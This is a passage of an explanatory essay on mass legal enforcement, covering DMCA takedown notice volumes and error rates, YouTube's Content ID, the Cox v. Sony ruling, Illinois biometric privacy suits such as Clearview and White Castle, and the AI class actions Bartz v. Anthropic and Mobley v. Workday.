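In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, before they send a takedown notice. But it also held that an owner who sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. Lenz therefore had to prove what Universal's staff had believed. The parties settled in 2018, 11 years after the removal of her video. The victim of a false notice has usually lost too little to justify such a long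 lawsuit, though the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, can now hear claims over false notices.

Larger victims are more successful at bringing cases. In November 2023 Google sued people it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send false takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, to remove competitors' shops from its search results. A shop owner whose listing was removed would have had no way to know about the others.

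### Billions of notices

A 2006 study by Urban and Quilter counted 734 notices to Google over a period that began in March 2002, according to a review of takedown research by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. By 28 November 2026, copyright owners had reported more than 21.3 billion web addresses to Google Search. Van der Sar took that total from Google's downloadable data in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, because Google's public page has shown 17.9 billion since May. Both totals count reported addresses, not all of which Google removed.

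In 2025 Google processed just over five billion reports, or nearly 10,000 a minute. It removed 54% of the reported links from its results. Another 35% were not in its index, so it put them on a list to keep them out. It had already received reports of 8%, and took no action on about 3%, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Reports reached 5.25 billion in the first 11 months of 2026.

No court could handle even a thousandth of this volume of notices. They also cost their senders little, since software finds the links and writes the forms. One company, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of the 2025 reports on behalf of book publishers. Between 2 and 6 October 2026, it went from reporting about 10 million links a day to fewer than 25,000, for reasons nobody has explained, and Google's monthly total fell from 551 million to 394 million. The number of reports therefore depends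 heavily on the equipment and contracts of a few senders, and is a poor measure of the amount of piracy.

Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, shows how easily copies return. Three of its web addresses differ only in their endings. In 2026, Google received reports of about 84 million links to each address and removed at least 90% of them. The publishers' agent had to report much the same library three times, and the site stayed online because Google can only remove links to it. A pirate site can register another ending for a few dollars. Removal still makes the books harder to find for people who don't know the new address, which is probably why publishers keep paying for it.

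Section 512 does not require platforms to look for infringing copies, so copyright owners have to search for them, and a copy that nobody reports can stay up indefinitely. Publishers and film studios hire companies to do the searching, but a photographer or self-published author has to find each copy alone and then send the notice.

### How many notices are wrong

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) made the most thorough check of takedown notices in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that Google and others had deposited in Lumen, a public archive. The requests came from a six-month period, and most concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of graduate law students reviewed the sample by hand.

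In 4.2% of requests, the link did not lead to the work the sender named, which comes to about 4.5 million requests when applied to the whole set. A further 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had identified the work or the copy well enough. One in 14 raised a possible fair use defence, and some senders were still reporting sites that had closed. Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google's URL takedown requests are invalid* reported that 28.4% of requests had at least one such problem.

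A "questionable" notice may be clumsy but still point to a pirated film, and most of the targets were file-sharing sites. The 4.2% figure is a firmer measure of outright mistakes. A critic on a University of Akron blog objects that the sample had only 1,826 requests, covered one search engine in mid-2013, and could not support the study's advice for the whole system. If the sample was random, it was large enough to estimate the 28.4% figure to within about two percentage points. The narrow source and the age of the data are better objections. Google helped fund the work, though Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on the methods or results.

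At the 2013 error rate, about 210 million of the reports in 2025 would have targeted the wrong material. The true figure is probably lower, because Link-Busters, the largest sender, mostly reports a small set of pirate libraries, and TorrentFreak considers it accurate. Other senders have mistakenly reported Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles and government websites. Google usually catches these mistakes when the site is well known, but obscure sites have less protection.

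Notices from individuals were much worse. In a separate sample about Google's image search, 70% of requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53% of all the requests, and these were probably all invalid. About 36% of the remaining requests were also doubtful, and many concerned personal disputes or subjects that copyright does not cover. A cheap and simple procedure helps small owners, but it also helps people who want to remove something for another reason. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly took down a news story about a company selling search-engine rankings.

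The study also drew on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online companies and notice senders. Most of the companies still received few enough notices for staff to read them. The largest had automated their handling of notices in response to automated senders, which allowed the senders to send more. Companies generally described counter-notices as impractical and rarely used. Some of the largest companies had begun to filter uploads, which section 512 does not require.

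### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube introduced its filter in 2007, the year Viacom, a film and television company, sued it for $1 billion over clips that users had uploaded. In 2012 an appeals court held that YouTube did not lose its safe harbor by being generally aware of infringement, and that Viacom had to show YouTube knew of specific infringing clips. The companies settled in 2014. Viacom never won damages, but the threat of lawsuits from large copyright owners gave YouTube a strong reason to offer them something better than takedown notices.

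Under Content ID, a copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film. YouTube's software turns the copy into a digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with its collection of fingerprints. When it finds a match, it follows the instruction the owner gave in advance, which can vary by country. The owner can block the video, run advertisements on it and take some or all of the money, or track how many people watch it, according to Google's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

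YouTube's Content ID system made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These were more than 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Copyright owners chose to earn money from the video in more than 90% of cases. By December 2024 they had received over $12 billion, about $3 billion of it in the previous two years.

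These payments are the clearest success in the history of online copyright. The RIAA's settlements, at $3,500 each for 35,000 people, would have come to about $120 million before legal costs. Content ID has paid owners a hundred times as much and left most of the videos online. The money comes from advertisers, so nobody has to collect from a teenager or a single mother. The system also depends on an unusual feature of copyright harm, which is that a copied song can earn advertising money for its owner. A fake sexual image or a scam call produces no income that a victim would want to share.

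Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total. They won 67% of those disputes, usually because the owner dropped the claim or did not reply in time. If the owner rejects a dispute, the uploader can appeal, and uploaders won 75% of appeals. An owner who still maintains the claim must eventually sue or drop it. That stage involved 10,698 claims in 2025, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit, or less than one lawsuit for every 23 million claims made that year.

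In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert give reason to doubt that a low dispute rate means nearly all the claims were right. They privately uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube, with music whose legal status they knew, and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone, mainly because of what they call copyright trolls, who claim rights they do not have. It also missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They found that the software was advanced and that the errors came mostly from YouTube's rules about who could use it.

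These percentages describe how Content ID treated test uploads. They do not mean that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are false, since most of the music that people put in ordinary videos is probably in copyright. But the test does show that an innocent upload can easily attract a claim. Most uploaders don't dispute a claim, since it usually costs them advertising income that they may never have expected. But they appealed 9.9% of the removals that owners requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID.

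### Who gets the automatic tools

Only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it. The web form is open to anyone, and 295,531 people and companies used it to request removals. The Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a user's videos on other channels, is more widely available than Content ID but not open to everyone. More than three million channels had access to it at the end of 2023, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Unlike Content ID, it does not let users earn money from the copies.

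YouTube reserves Content ID for owners with complicated needs, such as record labels and film studios, which it says is to prevent abuse. It judged more than 6% of removal requests sent through its web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, and attempted abuse was more than ten times as common there as in its restricted tools. Some control over access makes sense, because anyone allowed to use Content ID can take money from thousands of strangers' videos at once. But Bechtold and colleagues found that the system works better for major labels than for independent ones, and the trolls in their test had gained access anyway. An independent musician can make claims through a distributor with access, but the distributor takes part of the income.

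Access to automatic matching doesn't guarantee protection, because uploaders can alter a film's picture or sound to defeat the match. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads, many of them films from major studios, that drew more than 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time of its release in May 2025.

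Since 2019, European Union law has required large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, and to stop copies from returning after a notice. This moves some of the work of searching for copies from owners to platforms. EFF argues that mandatory filters would entrench YouTube, because no competitor could afford to build a similar system and pay rights holders on the same scale. Smaller companies told Urban and colleagues that they could not afford filters.

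### Copies made with AI

Content ID detects copies of works in its collection, but AI tools can imitate an artist without copying a recording. In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated voices resembling those of the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd. US copyright in a sound recording does not cover a new recording that merely imitates the old one. Universal Music had the song removed from YouTube by citing a short sample of a real recording at the start. Without the sample, its notice would have had a much weaker basis. YouTube has since developed a tool within Content ID to detect AI imitations of singing voices.

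Software writes most of the takedown notices that Google receives, but such software existed long before language models. Google's published totals for Search and YouTube do not separate notices written by language models or uploads made with AI, so they cannot show how much either has added. Language models could help most with the false notices that people now write by hand, because they can produce a plausible story of ownership for each one. This removes a clue that reviewers use to spot false notices.

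### Cox v. Sony and the pressure on intermediaries

Platforms answer notices because they fear liability if they don't. The Supreme Court reduced that fear in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing over 10,000 songs. They sued in 2018, saying Cox had ignored the notices. Their evidence included a message in which the manager responsible for piracy complaints wrote "F the DMCA". A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019, or nearly $100,000 a song.

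In 2024 an appeals court rejected the verdict's finding of *vicarious liability*, which applies to a company that can control an infringement and profits directly from it. The court upheld the finding of *contributory liability* and ordered a new trial on damages, which could have reached $1.5 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The Supreme Court then reversed the contributory finding, holding that a company is liable on that ground only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers the company knows are infringing is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the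 ruling overturns decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge as sufficient.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson objected to the reasoning. Sotomayor wrote that it "upends the statutory incentive structure that Congress created", The American Bazaar reported. Congress offered a safe harbor in return for action against repeat infringers. An internet provider that is not liable has little need for a safe harbor, and therefore little legal reason to warn or disconnect anyone. As a result, the notices that replaced the RIAA's lawsuits in 2008 now put much less pressure on internet providers. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) calls the decision a major blow to the music industry's efforts to hold providers responsible.

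Cox had a reasonable argument that cutting off an internet connection can punish a whole family, university or hospital for one person's downloads. Phone customers face a similar problem when the FCC removes their provider from its database. But the ruling does not distinguish disconnecting a hospital from sending a warning letter, and it reduces the legal pressure to do either.

Hosts and search engines still have reasons to act on notices. Vicarious liability still applies, and a platform that sells advertising next to a pirated film is easier to accuse of profiting from it than a provider that charges a flat monthly fee. Large platforms also operate under European law and want licences from the same studios and labels. Google's behaviour has not visibly changed. Of the 3.4 billion links reported between early May and late November 2026, it removed 2.18 billion, and another 1.14 billion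 were not in its index. Smaller hosts, with no licences to protect, may respond differently.

The decision does not affect suits against people who copy, and Strike 3 filed more than 100 of those in one week of April 2026, according to The Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits*. It could matter more for companies that sell AI tools, and Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI services among those it may help. A general-purpose image or music generator has many lawful uses, so its maker could argue that it is no more responsible than Cox for customers who use the tool to copy.

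The *Cox* defence works only if the customer infringes, not if the company's own system makes the infringing copy. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, accusing the company both of copying the characters itself and of helping its users copy them.

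## Biometric privacy suits in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) lets a worker sue over a fingerprint time clock for statutory damages of $1,000 or $5,000. The worker already knows the employer's name, and the payroll lists nearly everyone else who used the clock, whereas a record company suing a file sharer starts with an IP address and has to find out who was using it. Plaintiffs have won large sums under BIPA from companies that scan faces, but they have sued ordinary employers far more often.

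### Consent and the right to sue

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, and it excludes photographs. A company can therefore keep a picture of someone's face, but measuring the face so that software can recognise it again may break the law.

Before collecting biometric data, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, any person "aggrieved" by a violation can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. If the person's actual loss is larger, they can recover that instead. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees and ask for an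 injunction.

For years hardly anyone sued under the act. Then Stacy Rosenbach sued the theme park company Six Flags for scanning her 14-year-old son's fingerprint without written consent, as EPIC's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* recounts. Six Flags argued that the boy was not "aggrieved" because he had suffered no actual injury. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation of his rights was enough for him to sue, according to Akin Gump's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). Plaintiffs in federal court still need standing, but the act also lets them sue in state court.

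### Settlements over face recognition

Facebook paid the largest BIPA settlement. It had measured faces in users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. More than one in five class members filed claims, and they received roughly $400 each. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion, also lists settlements of $100 million with Google, $92 million with TikTok and $35 million with Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

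Facebook changed the most, agreeing to switch face recognition off for users who had not opted in and to delete the face data of class members who did not give express consent. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern and unsettled regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only one of the reasons. Meta has since brought face recognition back for narrower purposes, such as spotting scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

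The other companies changed less. TikTok agreed not to collect biometric data unless it disclosed this in its privacy policy. A few months later, it disclosed in its US policy that it might collect "faceprints and voiceprints". Snap began asking Illinois users for consent inside the app, and Google Photos still groups pictures by face. These results are consistent with the act, which requires consent but does not ban face recognition.

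### Clearview AI and the 23% stake

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to measure the faces in them. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Several people filed class actions after *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020.

Clearview was easy to find but could not pay the damages it faced. If it had scanned only half of Illinois's nearly 13 million residents, it would owe about $6.4 billion at $1,000 each. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. The retired judge who mediated the case said it could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions. Investors' money and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to a court memo quoted by Biometric Update.

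Negotiations over cash failed, so in 2023 the two sides agreed on a share of the company's future value. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the 2024 valuation. A court-appointed official could instead sell the claim, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. An Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, a resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one. Lawyers' fees, which Fortune (2024) put at about $20 million, would come out of the same fund.

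Two class members, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the deal would leave Clearview free to continue its practices, might pay nothing, and would let class members profit from the growth of a business they had sued to stop. Twenty-three attorneys general took a broadly similar position, according to Biometric Update. The trial judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025. When the objectors appealed, a bipartisan group of states backed them and argued that a deal without an injunction should at least let people nationwide opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

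The Seventh Circuit threw out that approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the parties had divided the money. Every class representative who accepted the deal came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share. All eight original representatives had refused to agree, and the class lawyers had replaced them. The court told the trial judge to consider why if the parties reach another settlement. It did not object to the stake or to the lack of an injunction. A trial might have bankrupted Clearview before it paid anyone, and the claims from outside Illinois were weak.

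The objectors' complaint about profiting from the harm is stronger than the ruling suggests. Clearview can pay only if it stays in business, so an order ending the scanning would also have eliminated the fund. A class that wants both compensation and an end to the practice may have to choose one.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sought to change Clearview's conduct through its own BIPA suit. The suit ended in 2022 with a permanent order barring Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out, and it has extended that option to residents of some other states when new laws required it. It now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Members of the class action have not yet received any money.

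Public enforcement has not settled the matter either. Clearview is contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator, arguing that it does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### When every scan counted

White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its employees scan a fingerprint to see their pay records and use work computers. One of them, Latrina Cothron, sued. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan without proper consent was a new violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each.

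Potential damages were as severe for much smaller firms. An employee who scans in and out of work makes about 500 scans a year. Two weeks before *Cothron*, the same court had given BIPA plaintiffs five years to sue, and five years of scans at $1,000 each comes to $2.5 million per worker. A shop with 20 employees could face a $50 million claim for never asking them to sign consent forms. The later scans added little to the injury, since the employer already had the fingerprint.

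The judges acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left it to lawmakers to address, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). They also noted that courts have discretion over damages. Biometric Update reported that a federal judge used that discretion in June 2023 to set aside a $228 million award to truck drivers who had sued BNSF Railway, and that the parties then settled. White Castle settled in 2024 for $9.4 million, or about $1,000 a worker. Companies did not pay the sums that per-scan counting produced, but the threat of those sums gave plaintiffs' lawyers great leverage in negotiations.

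### The 2024 amendment

Illinois changed the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and that person can recover only once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026), a guide by lawyers who defend employers, points out that the amendment does not expressly limit claims over a missing destruction schedule, poor security or profiting from the data.

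Lawmakers did not say whether the cap applied to suits already in court. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that his fingerprints were scanned about 1,500 times at Union Pacific's railway facilities, so applying the cap could reduce his claim from $7.5 million to $5,000. At the appeal hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences" depended on how the court classified the change (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*).

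Under Illinois law, a change to remedies applies to pending cases, while a change to people's rights and duties normally does not. In *Clay v. Union Pacific* (April 2026), the Seventh Circuit reversed three federal trial judges who had refused to apply the cap to older suits. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages section, and that plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular sum because damages were discretionary.

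State courts do not have to follow *Clay*. Several had already ruled the other way, according to Mondaq. Illinois's appellate courts had not addressed the question when Thompson Coburn, a law firm, reviewed the decision. Some plaintiffs may end up in state court because their smaller claims may no longer reach the minimum amounts for federal jurisdiction.

### Filings before and after

The law firm Duane Morris, which defends companies in class actions, counts BIPA suits each year. The figures below come from *DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley, 2026) and Legal Newsline, a news site that covers litigation from a business perspective.

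| Year | BIPA suits filed |
|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | about 2 a year |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2019 | 321 |
| 2022 | 362 |
| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

Filings in Illinois state courts rose 65%, from 74 in the two months before *Cothron* to 122 in the two months after, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023). Annual filings then fell by about 65% between 2024 and 2025. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reported that lawyers rushed to file in 2024 between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, which explains part of the drop. But filings in 2024 and 2025 averaged about 290 a year, well below the 2023 figure.

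Lower damages are the most likely reason the suits slowed, and Maatman and Riley add that lawyers found other laws more lucrative. California's wiretapping act, for example, allows $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs use it against websites that track visitors. John Ochoa, a defence lawyer, told Legal Newsline that the suits were slowing partly because lawyers were "running out of people to sue".

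The remaining suits tend to target defendants with many customers or users. A per-person cap does little to protect a company that has recorded millions of people, even if it recorded each of them only once. Three suits accuse the Chicago Cubs and some of the club's security contractors of scanning fans' faces at its stadium, which the club denies. Others concern AI software that takes notes in meetings. Amundsen Davis' *Employers Beware* describes one alleging that Fireflies.AI stored the voiceprints of people in meetings without the required notice and consent. Plaintiffs have also sued Meta, Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA, alleging that they took voiceprints from public recordings to train AI, according to the plaintiffs' law firm BLB&G (2026).

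### Texas and Washington

Texas also requires consent before a company captures biometric data for a commercial purpose, but only its attorney general can sue. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The state first used the law in February 2022, 13 years after passing it, when it sued Meta over Facebook's photo tagging. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, though Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm that defends companies, notes that the deal also resolved claims under other Texas laws.

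These totals are much larger than the Illinois settlements, but Texas has more people, and Meta paid about $45 per resident there compared with about $51 in Illinois. Illinois users received cheques, while the Texas settlement went to the state. Illinois users also sued seven years before Texas did, and Meta had already announced the end of the tagging system by the time Texas filed its case.

Texas law could also produce absurd penalties, since one violation against each of ten million people would cost $250 billion. But the attorney general alone decides whom to sue and how much to accept, so a hamburger chain is unlikely to face a claim for billions over its time clocks. A worker whose employer breaks the law has no remedy under it if the attorney general chooses not to sue. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns that the law is a risk for any business whose practices Texas views unfavourably,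 and the state's view could depend on politics as well as harm.

Washington passed a biometric law in 2017 that only its attorney general can enforce. The law excludes data generated from photographs and video, which leaves out much of what Facebook and Clearview did. It has produced no settlement comparable to those in Illinois or Texas. A 2023 Washington law on health data, which it defines to include biometric data, lets residents sue, but they must prove an injury to their business or property and cannot simply collect a fixed sum.

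### Did the act deter or just cost employers money?

The best evidence of deterrence is that some companies have changed or withheld products. Facebook deleted its face data, and Clearview gave up its private customers. Google does not offer familiar-face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois, and Sony does not sell its robot dog there. Withholding these products also denies them to Illinois residents who would gladly have consented.

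The evidence that the act deterred employers is much weaker. Legal Newsline reports that the overwhelming majority of BIPA suits have targeted employers of all sizes, usually over scans that workers knew about. It reports settlements of more than $252 million in 2022 and $130 million to $140 million in each of the next two years. Lawyers typically took about a third. The act could not have deterred small firms that had never heard of it, and they had little chance to learn of it because there were almost no suits before 2017.

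On the other side, companies could mostly comply by giving notice, publishing a policy and getting a signature, and workers often had no real choice about the scan. A worker whose fingerprint data leaks cannot get a new fingerprint. Some settlements also pay workers well compared with other mass claims. Levine (2026), in *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*, estimates payments of $964 each to employees of an Illinois logistics company who scanned a hand or finger on its time clock. The class includes people who used the clock as late as August 2024, more than five years after *Rosenbach*. If the company was still scanning without proper consent then, years of publicity and lawsuits had not persuaded it to comply.

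Fewer suits could mean that more employers obtain consent or that lawyers earn less by suing those that don't, so the filing counts cannot settle the question. In either case, some of the cost to small firms was avoidable. New York City's biometric law, which also lets individuals sue, gives businesses 30 days to fix a violation. A similar period in Illinois would have spared employers who did not know about the consent form, but it would also have let those who did know wait for a complaint before complying.

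## Class actions against AI developers: Bartz v. Anthropic and Mobley v. Workday

One lawsuit can address harm to many people when the main legal question has the same answer for everyone and the members of the class can be identified. For example, Illinois workers who sued over a time clock had nearly identical claims because their employer had scanned all of them in the same way without the required consent. In AI cases, the members may be millions of authors or job applicants with little in common except that one company copied their books or its software sorted their applications. Two cases in the federal court in San Francisco have tested how large and varied a group a single suit can cover. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot over pirated books and won a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing over hiring software and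 have yet to reach a trial.

### Pirated books and lawful training

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Anthropic had taken most of its pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), which it knew were pirated. It downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from PiLiMi in July 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*.

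In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic got the books and what it did with them. He held that using them to train Claude was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative" (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). He also held that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

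That ruling left the authors with a simpler case, which depended on whether Anthropic had downloaded a given book from a pirate site, regardless of what it later did with the book.

### Certifying the class

Anthropic argued that establishing which books it had downloaded and who owned each one would be a nightmare. Judge Alsup disagreed in the *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), largely because Anthropic had already needed to identify the books for its own purposes. Its engineers had to find duplicates because training on several copies of one text made a model memorise it and perform worse. Anthropic also needed to identify books because it wanted to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted passages, and later to buy books it had pirated.

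Anthropic had catalogs listing each book's ISBN, the standard number publishers print on books, and its *hash value*, a short code computed from a file's contents that lets software recognise a matching file. An ISBN can lead to a copyright registration, which names the author and the owner. The company's own records therefore supplied most of what the plaintiffs needed to identify the class members.

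Alsup limited the class to books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and a copyright registered within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Every class member could therefore claim statutory damages, which copyright law allows only for works registered in time.

The limits also removed most of the books. The final list had 482,460 works, while Anthropic had assumed about five million different books when it estimated its possible damages. Owners of unlisted books keep their claims, but those who never registered their books would have to prove how much copying each one cost them or earned Anthropic. Some authors missed out on payment because their publisher had neglected to register their work. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they missed, according to *Bartz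 v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the main US writers' organisation.

### Why Anthropic settled

The table shows total damages at copyright's statutory minimum and maximum, both for the works on the final list and for the seven million copies the plaintiffs alleged. It also shows the $200 minimum for an innocent infringer and the $9,250 per song a jury awarded against Jammie Thomas-Rasset.

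| Award per work | 482,460 works | 7 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million | $1.4 billion |
| $750 | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $9,250 | $4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| $150,000 | $72 billion | $1.05 trillion |

The trillion-dollar figure circulated widely after certification. Authors Alliance (2025), which asked the appeals court to review the class, quoted law professor Edward Lee's phrase "business-ending liability". The figure was never realistic because the seven million copies included duplicates and many books that did not qualify. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* adds that constitutional limits would almost certainly have reduced such an award.

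Anthropic's potential liability was still large enough to explain the settlement, which pays $3,109 for each listed work. If a jury had awarded $9,250 a work, the expected cost of a one-in-three chance of losing would have been about the same as settling, and juries have awarded far more than $9,250 for a song. The authors had reasons to settle too. At $750 a work, they would have won less than a quarter of the $1.5 billion settlement, and if an appeals court had ruled for Anthropic, they would have won nothing.

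Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit that certification put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, while the request for an appeal was pending and a trial was set for December. As a result, no higher court has decided whether Alsup was right about the class or fair use. His ruling on training binds only the three named authors because he certified the class only for the piracy claims.

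The complaint about pressure to settle has some merit, because a company with a reasonable defence may still be unable to risk a loss in the tens of billions. But Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum damages for the listed works, and it had known the books were pirated. White Castle, by comparison, faced a $17 billion claim over fingerprint scans that its workers knew about.

### Claims, fees and payments

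Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The Authors Guild puts the usual claim rate in class actions at about 10%, roughly the rate in the Costco email settlement.

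The administrator had contact details for owners of nearly every listed work, and $3,000 was enough to justify filling out a claim form. The claims rate is also based on works rather than people, so a publisher's claim counts even if the author never replied. Only 350 owners opted out, removing 1,802 works from the settlement.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8%. She multiplied the value of the lawyers' hours, about $27.1 million, by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk of earning nothing. Lawyers in biometric suits against employers typically took about a third, so a very large fund can compensate people at a much lower cost per dollar. Two firms left out of the award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

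Unlike Clearview, Anthropic could afford to pay its settlement, but it negotiated instalments. Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion by early September and that the money had earned nearly $25 million in interest. Anthropic's stock market listing in November started a 30-day deadline for paying the last $450 million.

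The administrator scheduled the first payments, of $2,203.56 a work, for the week of 23 November 2026. They are about 70% of the total for each work, which implies around $3,150 after fees. The total can exceed $3,000 because the owners who claimed also share the money for unclaimed works. Trade book authors usually split the payment equally with their publisher, so many would get about $1,100 in the first round. Payments will be delayed for works whose claimants disagree about the split, and a court-appointed official will settle disputes they cannot resolve.

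The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. Some class members wanted more, including a licensing scheme and the deletion of AI models, but the judge said those requests went beyond the case. Members gave up claims over past copying and training but kept any claims over what Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

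Whether paying $3,000 a book deters piracy depends on what else the developer could have done. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* reports that HarperCollins had licensed books to a technology company for $5,000 each, which is more than the settlement pays. But under Alsup's ruling a developer can lawfully buy one printed copy and scan it, as Anthropic began doing in 2024. Spread over five million different books, the settlement costs about $300 each, perhaps ten times the price of a new copy. A developer that expects a similar suit therefore has good reason to buy its books, but no reason to ask authors for permission.

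### One hiring tool, many employers

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, disability and age. The age claim relies on *disparate impact*, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it screens out a protected group more often, even unintentionally. A rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer reached its decision. By suing the supplier, Mobley could challenge one company's software instead of many employers' separate decisions.

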